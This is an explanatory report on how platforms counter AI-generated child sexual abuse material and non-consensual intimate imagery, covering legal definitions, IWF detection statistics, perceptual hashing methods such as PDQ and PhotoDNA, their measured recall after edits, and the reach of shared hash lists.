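# Hash matching, deplatforming and model-side controls against AI-generated abusive imagery

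## Abusive imagery before and after generative AI

Online platforms limit abusive imagery mainly by comparing each upload with shared lists of files that reviewers have confirmed as abusive, and by banning the people, forums and websites that circulate such files. Both methods date from when nearly every abusive image began with a camera. Generative AI, which produces new pictures or video from a written description or an existing photograph, lets people make abusive images that are not on any list. Some developers of generative models have added their own controls on the training data, the model or the service that runs it.

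The misuse of AI for sexual imagery began with face-swapping tools. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates the larger change to 2021 and 2022, when developers released open-source image models that even people without technical skill could misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material, began monitoring AI imagery in early 2023.

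### CSAM and NCII

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos showing the sexual abuse of children, including realistic synthetic ones where the law treats them alike. UK law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if nobody can tell it from one, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Cartoons and other non-photographic images fall under a separate offence. Some EU member states have not made AI-generated CSAM illegal, and a US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of it, though not its production.

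Synthetic imagery covers images that a model generates from scratch and real photographs that someone has altered with AI. "Deepfake" usually refers to the altered photographs.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images, including deepfakes, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Whether an image of an adult is abusive depends on consent, which a reviewer may be unable to determine from the picture alone. Consent is irrelevant for images of children, so age separates the two categories, and it can be hard to judge by eye. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) describes analysts asking police forces, hotlines and child reporting services to verify ages, because an older teenager can look like an adult.

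A nudification tool is a service or app that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image, and it can produce either kind of material. Much of the known use is among young people. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

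### Why synthetic images count as harm

Offenders make sexual images of real children from innocent photographs, and they make new scenes of children whose abusers photographed them years ago. So the argument some people make, that a synthetic image harms nobody because nobody abused a child to make it, often rests on a false premise. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a survivor it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Images of that abuse have circulated widely, and offenders have since used them to train freely downloadable models that can generate new images of her as a child.

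Most evidence on how this affects survivors predates generative AI. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they lived in constant fear of being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had happened. Those answers concern photographs, but a stranger can recognise a face from a synthetic image just as well, and a new image may show worse abuse than the survivor suffered. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research by Thorn, a US child-safety organisation, that addresses deepfake nudes more directly. In it, 84% of teenagers and young adults said such images harm the person depicted.

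When police find an image of an unknown child, they have to work out whether that child exists and is in danger. Until they establish that a realistic image is fake, it takes up as much of their time as a real photograph, even if the child is wholly fictional. AI editing can also remove details from a real photograph, such as features of a room, that would have helped police find the victim. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, platforms do not always label AI material when they report it, which makes it harder to decide which cases are urgent. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes a problem for prosecutors, the "deepfake defence", in which an offender says that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI model.

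The evidence about viewers is less settled. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic CSAM may make abuse seem normal and draw in people previously deterred by the law or their own scruples. Part of the support comes from surveys of CSAM users, including a 2021 survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children. Of its 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. These answers cannot establish that the viewing caused the contact, and the survey predates the spread of AI image generators.

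Some population studies, however, have found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography, including CSAM, became easier to obtain. These are natural experiments, in which many other things changed at the same time. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri suggested in 2018, before the current generation of tools, that material involving no real child might serve some people as an outlet. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that anyone who calls AI-generated CSAM harmless, or less harmful, needs extraordinary evidence. They leave open a carefully controlled therapeutic use of a different kind of synthetic material, which would neither depict real children nor derive from images of them. Any research on it, they say, should face close ethical scrutiny and strict standards of evidence. However this dispute is resolved, the case for treating realistic synthetic CSAM as harmful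 can rest on the harm to the children depicted and the time it takes from investigators.

### The path of a file

Suppose a pupil puts a classmate's holiday photograph through a nudification tool and gets a fake nude image within moments. He posts it to a group chat. Another member saves it, crops it and uploads it to an image-hosting site. A forum links to that page, and strangers download the picture and repost it elsewhere, so copies may circulate for years.

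Controls can act on this path at three points:

- the generator, where a developer can build a model that is poor at producing such images, or an operator can refuse the request
- the copy, where a platform can check each upload and block those it recognises
- the people and places that circulate the file, where a platform can close an account or forum, and a hosting company or app store can drop a whole service.

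Each of these controls has a gap. An operator can refuse requests only on a system that it runs, and the Internet Watch Foundation reports that offenders prefer to run open-source models on their own machines, partly because they fear that an online service could trace them. Hash matching does not catch a file that stays on a private device, and a banned user can move to another service. Members of the public can also come across the material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes people clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media and reaching chatbot sites that offered criminal images of simulated child characters.

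The check on copies depends largely on whether a file is known or unseen. Known material is a file that someone has found, assessed and added to a hash list, a shared database of image fingerprints that platforms check uploads against. Unseen material is on no hash list, whether it is newly photographed or newly generated. In the example, the fake image is unseen until the classmate reports it and an analyst confirms that it is illegal and adds its fingerprint to the list. A platform that uses the list can then block the next copy. If the pupil makes a second fake from the same holiday photograph, that image is also unseen at first.

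The IWF puts realistic AI images on its hash list alongside photographs, so a generated file can become known material like any other. However, generative AI changes how quickly and cheaply previously unseen files can appear.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a detection tool works. Recall is the share of abusive files that the tool catches. If a test set contains 100 abusive files and the tool flags 80 of them, its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are abusive. If the tool flagged 90 files in all, including those 80, its precision is 80 out of 90, or about 89%.

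Low recall leaves abusive imagery online, while low precision sends harmless pictures to human reviewers and can bring suspicion on innocent people. An operator can often increase one while reducing the other by changing how readily the tool flags files.

Recall also depends on which files are in the test, so a recall figure means little without a description of the test set. If a matching tool catches 95 of 100 copies of known files and none of 100 newly generated ones, its recall is 95% on the known files and 47.5% on the two sets together. Nobody can calculate recall exactly on the open internet, because nobody knows how many abusive files it contains.

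### What the counts measure

The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated CSAM come from the IWF. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. This count excludes video, and the latest video figure is for 2025.

| Period | AI still images | AI videos | Reports containing realistic AI imagery |
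|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 (by subtraction) | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 (later given as 4,512) | 3,443 | 491 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not given | not given |

The 2025 data pages of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) put the year's still images at 4,586, but coverage of the 2026 figures uses 4,512. The lower number is probably not one newspaper's error, because BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026), a Belgian report based on news agency copy, also gives it, and the reported 40% increase works only with 4,512. (With 4,586 the rise is just under 38%.) The difference of 74 images does not match any category that the IWF reports separately. The 4,586 included 180 "grids", single files made up of several pictures, but removing those would leave 4,406. A further 81 non-photographic images were never part of the total. The IWF has not explained the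 difference in its published figures for 2025. The most likely reason is a routine revision, with analysts reclassifying some images or removing duplicates after the first count. The video total also changed, from 3,440 in the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), published in January, to 3,443 in later publications. Neither change affects the direction of the trend.

Including 2024 changes the comparison much more, because 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF counted 15,036 AI images and videos over 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them in 2025. That leaves 7,007 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising in 2026, and the half-year figure of 6,310 is below the total for 2024.

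The number of AI videos, by contrast, rose. The Japan Times (2025) reported 1,286 in the first half of 2025, against two in the same months of 2024, and over 2,100 more were found in the second half of the year. Of the year's AI videos, 65% fell into Category A, the most severe grade in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The IWF links the rise to the release of several open-source video models in 2025, and its analysts had the impression that offenders were moving from still images to video. It also says the total depends on where its analysts looked and what the public reported.

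All these numbers count detections, meaning items that somebody found, examined and classified. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) states that its findings do not measure global prevalence, the amount that exists worldwide. Its material comes from reports by the public, companies, police and other hotlines, and from its own searches, so one productive search can shift a year's total. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recount that in 2023, one month's material from one dark web forum gave the IWF over 20,000 explicit pictures that it suspected were AI-made, although only some were illegal. Material on private devices or in encrypted exchanges may never reach an analyst. A surge in US reports linked to AI training data is another case where the count depended on the search.

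The figures also depend on the unit of counting. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports containing realistic AI imagery rose by 154%, while the number of images and videos rose by only about 15%. A change in counting method can also alter the totals. When the IWF began tagging every child in an image separately, this added 70,898 children to its 2024 data, according to Safe Online's *Data collection*, with no change in the images themselves.

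Report Remove, a service through which under-18s in the UK can ask for help removing sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that these figures record what children believed, and that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The number of reports also depends on how many children know about the service.

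AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. That share depends on analysts recognising fakes. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reported that they look for obvious mistakes, among other signs, and such mistakes are becoming rarer. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, writes that her experts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the scene never took place. They may record a convincing fake of a child they have never seen as a photograph, so the true share among the images they handled could well be higher.

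## How perceptual hashing recognises a copy

The fingerprints on a hash list are short codes, or hashes, that an algorithm called a hash function calculates from the files. A platform can therefore check uploads without holding the abusive images. A hash function always gives the same hash for the same file, but how much the hash changes when the file changes depends on the type of function.

### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

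A cryptographic hash function gives unrelated hashes for files that differ in any way, even by a single pixel. If two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes is very fast, and police forces have long used functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 to find exact copies in seized material.

Pictures often change as people share them, though. A messaging service compresses a photograph to save space, a website shrinks it, or somebody adds a caption. The picture still looks the same to a person, but its cryptographic hash no longer matches. Each missed copy means that an investigator has to look at the abuse again. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, conservatively estimates that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement.

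A perceptual hash function gives similar hashes for pictures that look similar, so it can match a copy that has been slightly changed. It also produces more errors than exact matching. Two versions of one picture sometimes get very different hashes, and two different pictures sometimes get similar ones.

### Calculating a simple hash

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the UK's communications regulator, explains the method with a simplified version of average hashing (aHash), one of the most basic perceptual hash functions. The algorithm takes five steps:

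1. It converts the picture to greyscale, so that each pixel has only a brightness.
2. It shrinks the picture, which removes fine detail.
3. It divides the picture into a grid of 5 by 5 cells.
4. It averages the brightness of the pixels in each cell.
5. It marks a cell 1 if it is brighter than the average of all 25 cells, and 0 if it is not.

The hash is the 25 marks read row by row, which in Ofcom's example gives 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Each mark is one bit. The full version of aHash uses an 8-by-8 grid, so its hash has 64 bits.

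Compression alters many pixels slightly, but it barely changes the average brightness of a whole cell. Brightening the entire picture raises the brightness of every cell along with the overall average, so most marks stay the same. A mark is most likely to change if its cell's brightness was already close to the overall average.

### The matching rule

To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. This count is the Hamming distance. Dividing it by the length of the hash gives a figure between 0 and 1:

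d(h1, h2) = number of bits that differ ÷ number of bits in each hash

Two pictures match if d(h1, h2) is at or below a threshold the operator has chosen. With 25-bit hashes and a threshold of 0.1, matching hashes can differ in at most two bits, because three differences would give 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12. The table applies the rule to the hash above and two made-up ones.

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ | Distance | Match at 0.1? |
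|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | – | – | – |
| Edited copy | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11010 | 2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| New picture of the same scene | 00110 00110 10110 11100 11111 | 12 | 0.48 | No |

The hashes of two unrelated pictures match on about half their bits by chance, so their distance is usually close to 0.5. At 0.48, the new picture in the table is about as far from the known image as an unrelated picture would be, even though it shows the same scene.

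A platform compares an upload's hash with every hash on its list and flags the upload if at least one is within the threshold distance.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Ofcom sorts perceptual hash functions into three families by whether they divide a picture into squares, break it down into waves or use machine learning.

PhotoDNA belongs with aHash in the first family. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed it in 2009 to detect CSAM. Like aHash, it divides a picture into squares, but it records the strength of the edges in each square, where light changes to dark. Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations and has not published it in full. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) describes PhotoDNA as the de facto standard for detecting CSAM, but leaves it out of its tests because it was not readily available. The public test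 results below all concern other functions, so they are an uncertain guide to how PhotoDNA performs.

The second family treats a greyscale picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves carry the general layout of light and dark, and fine waves carry texture and detail. Compression and shrinking mostly affect the fine waves. An older function called pHash shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to measure the strength of each wave. It then keeps 64 of the broadest waves and marks each one 1 if its strength is above the average and 0 if it is not.

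Meta released PDQ, its refinement of pHash, as free software in 2019. PDQ shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, a larger size than pHash uses, and keeps a 16 by 16 block of wave strengths. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the others become 0, which gives a hash of 256 bits. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score. A low score means the picture is nearly featureless, like a plain background, and its hash could easily match something unrelated.

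The third family uses features learned through training. Apple's NeuralHash passes a picture through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers describing its appearance. NeuralHash then multiplies this list by a fixed table of numbers and reduces the result to 96 bits.

Hashes from different functions cannot be compared. Ofcom knew of no way to convert an existing list of hashes from one function to another, so an operator that switches functions has to recalculate every hash from the original files. The operator may not have kept those files, and in some cases the law may not allow it to keep them.

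### Recall after ordinary edits

Three public tests show how well these functions match images after everyday changes. Only Dalins and colleagues used real abuse imagery. Police had reviewed their 225,887 pictures, which came from ten Australian investigations, and classified them as child exploitation material. The researchers altered each picture automatically and compared its new PDQ hash with the old one. They used the threshold PDQ's developers recommend for a confident match, a difference of 30 bits out of 256, or about 0.12.

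After conversion to another file format, 99.96% of the pictures still matched, and about 95% kept the same hash. Nearly all thumbnails 256 pixels long also matched. Matching became less reliable as the thumbnails shrank, and at 32 pixels little remained to compare. Adding a short piece of text rarely affected matching. A large opaque logo made PDQ miss just over half the pictures at that threshold, though the researchers regarded this as an extreme case. Cropping disrupted matching the most, and even a light crop took the distance past 30 bits.

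McKeown and Buchanan measured distances on a much more varied collection of about a million photographs from Flickr. They edited 250,000 of them and compared each edited copy with its original. For the top row of the table, they compared about 50 million random pairs of different photographs.

| Comparison | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.497 |
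| Original and heavily compressed copy | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Original and copy enlarged by half | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Original and 96-pixel thumbnail | 0.072 | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Original and copy with a small watermark | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.055 |
| Original and copy with 5% cropped from each side | 0.326 | 0.169 | 0.061 |

These are average distances, and individual pictures varied widely. For nearly every edit, each function handled at least one picture badly. Still, the pattern agrees with the police test. Compression and resizing barely change the hash. Cropping changes it more because it moves the contents of the picture relative to the frame, so when the algorithm fits the cropped version to its usual size, each part of the grid covers something slightly different. NeuralHash depends less on exact position and handles cropping better.

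The most recent test measures recall directly. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), who work at the company Original Pictures Technologies, compared 21 ways of fingerprinting images to trace where a picture came from. They took 2,000 of the 98,985 Amazon product photographs in their registry, put each through 35 edits and searched the registry for the original. PhotoDNA was again missing, because its licence covers only child-safety work.

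PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies at a strict threshold, chosen so that only about one in ten million comparisons between a registered photograph and an unregistered one would produce a false match. It found nearly all copies that had been compressed, resized or changed in brightness or colour, but it never ranked the correct original first after a central crop that kept 70% of the width and height. It also failed when the photograph was only one part of a larger composite image.

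The 49.5% recall is not an estimate of what a platform would catch, because the benchmark gave equal weight to mild and drastic edits. Recall would be much higher on a platform where most copies had only been recompressed. Product photographs also differ from pictures of people, as many show a single object on a white background.

PDQ can avoid some of these losses by calculating extra hashes for the mirrored and quarter-turned versions of a picture, which raised recall to 54.6%. Neural networks did better. The smaller version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, found 61.2% of the altered copies, and after the same 70% crop it ranked the right original first 91% of the time. SSCD, a network trained specifically to detect copies, found 71.2% of the altered copies.

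Such networks are cheap to run. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimated the computing cost for a million images at about $0.66 with DINOv2 and $1.29 with PDQ. But the DINOv2 fingerprint takes up 12,288 bits, compared with 256 for PDQ, and its recall fell to 51.9% when the researchers compressed it to 256 bits. A platform that switched would also need a list of known material in the new format.

These figures describe edits that happen in normal use. Researchers have also shown that deliberate attacks can defeat deployed hash functions, although in 2022 Ofcom found little evidence on how well this would work at scale.

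### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold catches more altered copies because it allows larger differences, but it also matches more unrelated pictures. Suppose that each bit of the 25-bit hash independently has an even chance of agreeing between two unrelated pictures. At a threshold of 0.1, up to two bits may differ, and about one unrelated pair in 103,000 will match by accident. At 0.3, up to seven bits may differ, and about one pair in 46 will match.

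Even the first of these rates would be too high to be useful, because a platform comparing uploads with a list of a million hashes would see about ten accidental matches for every harmless picture. This is one reason working systems use longer hashes. With 256 bits and a threshold of 30, hashes made by coin tosses would practically never match.

The hashes of two different pictures can be somewhat more alike than random bits, because many pictures have the same basic layout, such as a face in front of a plain wall. McKeown and Buchanan compared 50 million random pairs of Flickr photographs, and at least one pair had PDQ hashes only 10 bits apart. Those two photographs may have been nearly identical, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates from the collection. Overall, PDQ performed well on this measure, with distances between different photographs staying close to 0.5, or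 half the bits.

Research on *client-side scanning*, in which software checks pictures on a user's own device, has used a much looser setting. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used thresholds of 0.325 for PDQ and 0.1 for NeuralHash, each of which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images. The PDQ threshold allows 83 bits to differ, nearly three times the recommended limit. In the Flickr test, the median distance after the 5% crop was 0.328, so this threshold would have caught a little under half of the cropped copies, while the recommended limit would have caught very few.

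Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the abusive copies are. If a platform receives 100 million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are copies of known abusive images, a tool that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pictures would send reviewers about a million false alarms a day. Even if the tool caught every copy, only roughly 0.1% of the pictures it flagged would be copies of known abusive images.

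The product-photograph benchmark shows the same trade-off. At the strict setting, PDQ wrongly matched 267 (1%) of the 26,820 queries from photographs that were not in the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues then tried a much looser threshold and added a second check for matching details in the two pictures. Recall rose from 49.5% to 55.9%, but false matches rose to 2,565, nearly ten times as many. Relaxing the threshold further could not have raised recall much, because PDQ ranked the correct original first for only 57.9% of the altered copies.

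The number of false matches also depends on the size of the list. If each comparison has a probability p of a false match and the list contains N hashes, an unlisted picture will produce N × p false matches on average. For the registry of 98,985 photographs, a rate of one in ten million gives about one false match for every hundred unlisted pictures. To be sure of staying at or below that level with ten million hashes, an operator would need a rate of one in a billion, which is lower than the benchmark could measure. As a list grows, its operator therefore has to accept more false matches or tighten the threshold and miss more edited copies.

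What counts as a false match depends partly on how one defines a copy. Many of the errors in the benchmark involved near-copies, such as the same artwork printed on two phone cases. Kazempourradi and colleagues had removed most near-duplicates before the main test. When they left them in and counted matches between them as errors, they had to tighten the threshold so far that PDQ's recall fell to 21.4%. Confusing two products is a real mistake in a seller's catalogue, but a platform looking for abusive images would usually want to find a recoloured version of a known file, so the main figures are probably more relevant here.

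### Hashing video

The simplest way to recognise a video is to take a cryptographic hash of the whole file. In 2022, StopNCII, a service for adults worried about the sharing of their intimate images, used PDQ for images and MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos. A video that a website had recompressed would therefore no longer match.

Other systems treat a video as a series of pictures. PhotoDNA for Video, released in 2018, selects frames and calculates a PhotoDNA hash for each. vPDQ does the same with PDQ. The version that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested took one frame per second and scored a video by the share of its frames that closely matched a frame of the known video. This approach can recognise a clip taken from a longer video because its frames still have counterparts in the original.

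Meta's TMK+PDQF instead produces one much larger fingerprint for the whole video. It first converts the video to 15 frames per second and calculates PDQ's wave strengths for each frame, without reducing them to 1s and 0s. It stores two summaries of the results. The short one, about one kilobyte, is a plain average of all the frames. The long one, 256 kilobytes, contains weighted averages that record how the picture changes over time.

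The program compares fingerprints in two stages. It first scores the short summaries on a scale from −1 to 1, and compares the long ones only if that score reaches 0.7. The second score runs from 0 to 1 and must also reach 0.7. Unlike with a Hamming distance, a higher score means a closer match. The complete fingerprint is about 8,000 times the size of a PDQ hash, so the first stage saves a lot of computation.

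Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos from the same police investigations. It matched every video after they changed the format, compression or size, but was less reliable when they cropped the frame or added new material. Calculating a video's fingerprint took about 2.5% of its running time.

In the 2026 benchmark, which applied 24 edits to 120 short clips, vPDQ matched 57.7% of the altered versions and TMK+PDQF matched 63.1%. The researchers had set the thresholds to allow false matches for 1% of unregistered clips, but the actual rates were 3.2% and 6.6%. They set each threshold using only 20 clips, many from the same few films, so these figures are rough. No public test has measured video matching nearly as precisely as still-image matching.

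### What a match means

A match means two pictures are alike as a whole. The hash contains no information about who or what is in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

Kazempourradi and colleagues searched their registry of product photographs with 1,000 different photographs of products already in it. PDQ almost never matched one of these to the registered picture of the same product. This is correct behaviour for hash matching, since a different photograph is a different file. A hash of one abusive image therefore does not help a platform recognise another image of the same child, whether a camera or a generative model produced it.

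The opposite error, a match between unrelated images, can surprise a human reviewer. Ofcom reproduces two ordinary, unaltered photographs from a public research collection that look nothing alike but have the same NeuralHash. No threshold could separate this pair, because the distance between their hashes is zero. A platform can catch such an error only by looking at the flagged picture or comparing it with the known image in some other way.

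Someone decides that a picture is abusive when they add it to the list, and the platform applies that decision to anything that looks sufficiently similar. Hash matching measures only this similarity, so it cannot determine whether a picture is abusive.

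## Shared hash lists and their measured effect

The quality of a hash list depends on the decisions about what to include. Trained staff review every file before its hash is added to the main child-protection lists, but nobody reviews the files on lists that victims build themselves until a platform finds a match.

### How a file gets onto a list

The non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files. Analysts label the files they review with the type of content and the child's estimated age range. NCMEC's systems recognise a file when it arrives again, so staff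 see fewer repeats. Analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list that NCMEC shares with companies.

At the IWF, an assessor grades each image or video for severity and records what it shows, software creates the hash, and a separate team reviews the assessments. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, staff assessed 514,831 files in 2025, of which 317,101 were new to the list. They looked at the rest again to check a grade or add detail.

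The IWF also exchanges images and hashes with the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database, which police use in investigations. Police intelligence can settle cases that the image alone cannot, such as close-ups or obscured images. Because the IWF records in detail what each file shows, companies can apply the list under the laws of several countries, including the UK, the US and Australia.

Hashes from different functions are incompatible, so the IWF also lets safety-technology companies calculate their own hashes from its images in a secure environment. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, the companies can do this without storing the images.

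StopNCII, the service for adults, belongs to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity. A person chooses an intimate picture of themselves on their own phone or computer, where the software calculates its hash, and only the hash leaves the device. NCMEC's Take It Down does the same for people whose images date from before they turned 18. Neither organisation sees the pictures, which makes the services easier for victims to trust but prevents the organisations from checking the images behind the hashes they add.

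The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist content. Member companies add hashes of images, videos and texts that they judge to meet its criteria.

### What a platform does with a match

When an upload matches a child-protection list, a platform can block the file, remove earlier copies and close the account. A US company must also report what it finds, although using NCMEC's list is voluntary. NCMEC refers a report to police if the company has supplied enough information to act on, usually including the user's details and a possible location. It marks others as informational because they lack such details or because the image is viral and many people have already reported it. In more than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had taken place, so a platform can remove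 a matched file without giving police a usable lead.

A match with a hash submitted by a victim requires more judgement, because the platform may be the first to see the picture. Moderators check that it is an intimate image before they block it. A search engine can only remove the picture from its results, and the file stays on the host website. Each GIFCT member applies its own rules to a match, so the same video may be removed from one service and stay on another.

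A company can also act inconsistently on content it has already judged. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, wrote to Meta in September 2026 about abusive advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, had found on the company's services. According to Chiu (2026), Meta removed one advertisement containing CSAM but decided that an identical one did not break its rules. The Tech Transparency Project says in *Broken Promises* that it reported all the advertisements it found to NCMEC. Any hash function can match identical files, so the fault probably lay in how Meta used its tools or in its reviewers' decisions.

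### Size, checking and membership

The table gives the latest totals for the five lists. The GIFCT figure is from GIFCT (2025), and the StopNCII figures are from SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

| List | Size | Check before listing | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC, child abuse | over 12.1 million hashes, end of 2025 | at least three reviews by analysts | 78 companies |
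| IWF, child abuse | 3,224,085 hashes, end of 2025 | human grading and quality checks | 54 IWF members |
| GIFCT, terrorism | 408,000 distinct items, end of 2024 | by the member company that adds the item | GIFCT members |
| StopNCII, adults | about 2 million images, late 2025 | none by SWGfL | 17 named services |
| Take It Down, under-18s | over 273,000 files submitted during 2025 | none by NCMEC | participating platforms |

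These totals cannot be added together or ranked, because the same abuse image can be on both the NCMEC and IWF lists, and the Take It Down figure covers submissions in a single year. A longer list does not necessarily give more protection, since one widely shared video may matter more than thousands of pictures that nobody will upload again.

Few online companies use shared hash lists. Over 2,000 have registered to report to NCMEC, but only 78 use its hash list. More than 200 organisations belong to the IWF, and about a quarter of them subscribe to its hashes. StopNCII's 17 services include Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, along with TikTok, X, OnlyFans and Microsoft's Bing. Telegram, which carried the South Korean school deepfakes, is not among them.

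The number of companies using shared hash lists understates the lists' coverage, because a few very large platforms carry much of the traffic. Five companies made more than 75% of the industry's reports to NCMEC in 2025. Small image hosts and forums that don't use the lists are a more serious gap than their size suggests, because people who want to share abusive files can choose them.

The work required to join does not seem to explain why so many companies stay out, at least among those with their own engineers. The chief executive of OnlyFans told British MPs in 2024 that the first phase of connecting to StopNCII took about 80 hours of technical work, and that upkeep took four or five hours a month. GIFCT is still growing, and its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists seven new members, a record for one year, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic.

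### How much reported material is copied

Matching is worthwhile only if people keep uploading the same files. Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* provides the best-known evidence that they do. It covers the illegal content that Facebook and Instagram reported to NCMEC in two months of 2020. More than 90% of this content was the same as, or looked similar to, content reported before, and copies of six videos made up more than half of the total.

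Meta studied only material it had reported, and automated tools that look for copies of known files had found much of it. The campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024) calls Meta's use of the finding "wildly deceptive" for this reason. The wording is harsh, but the statistical objection is sound. Suppose people upload 1,000 copies of known files and 1,000 new ones. If matching catches 900 of the copies and users report 50 of the new files, about 95% of the platform's reports will concern copies, even though half of the abusive uploads were new.

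The finding shows that a very small number of files can account for a very large number of uploads. It does not show what proportion of all abusive files on Facebook are copies, and it predates the spread of AI image generators.

NCMEC's figures cover the whole industry and are more recent. In 2025, companies sent it 29.4 million images, 13.9 million of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 7.3 million of them unique. On average, each unique image arrived about twice and each unique video between three and four times.

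These figures look much lower than Meta's, but the two may be consistent because Meta compared its content with anything reported earlier. A picture reported once in 2019 and once in 2025 would be a copy by Meta's measure, yet it could still be one of the unique images of 2025. The NCMEC figures also come from what companies detected, so they share the bias towards known files. Even so, tens of millions of files in one year were repeats, so hash matching remains useful.

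### Blocked copies of the Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The stream was new, so its hash was not on any list. According to Facebook, the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

Copies then spread quickly. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours and stopped more than 1.2 million of those at upload. It also found over 800 visibly different versions, which it shared with other companies through GIFCT's database.

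These numbers show that a platform can block a known video on a huge scale within hours of identifying it. They also imply that up to 300,000 copies got onto the site before Facebook removed them. Facebook stopped 80% of the removed copies early (1.2 million of 1.5 million), but the figures don't give the system's recall because neither includes copies that nobody found. They also count attempts, and one determined person can make hundreds with the same file.

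GIFCT members share information through its Incident Response Framework after an attack with a significant online element. GIFCT activated the framework, putting companies on alert, seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. The rise could reflect more attacks or a greater readiness to respond.

### Matches and circulation

Victims need to know whether a hash list makes people less likely to come across their images. A good study would follow a fixed set of files before and after some platforms started using a list, and compare the results with similar platforms that had not. It would have to search for copies by some means other than the list, or it would miss the same files as the system it was testing. The yearly figures from NCMEC, the IWF, GIFCT and SWGfL count hashes, members, reports and removals, and do not measure how likely people are to come across the images.

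Some of NCMEC's numbers come a little closer to measuring effect. In 2025 it sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about explicit or exploitative content, and images and videos came down after an average of 2.6 days. That average measures how long a file stays up once someone has found and reported it, but not how many files nobody found.

According to NCMEC, images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to it. NCMEC's *2025 Impact Report* states that police have identified more than 35,620 child victims, and that 3,591 of them appear in images people still actively trade. Hash lists have not ended the trade in known material, and it is unknown how much larger that trade would be without them.

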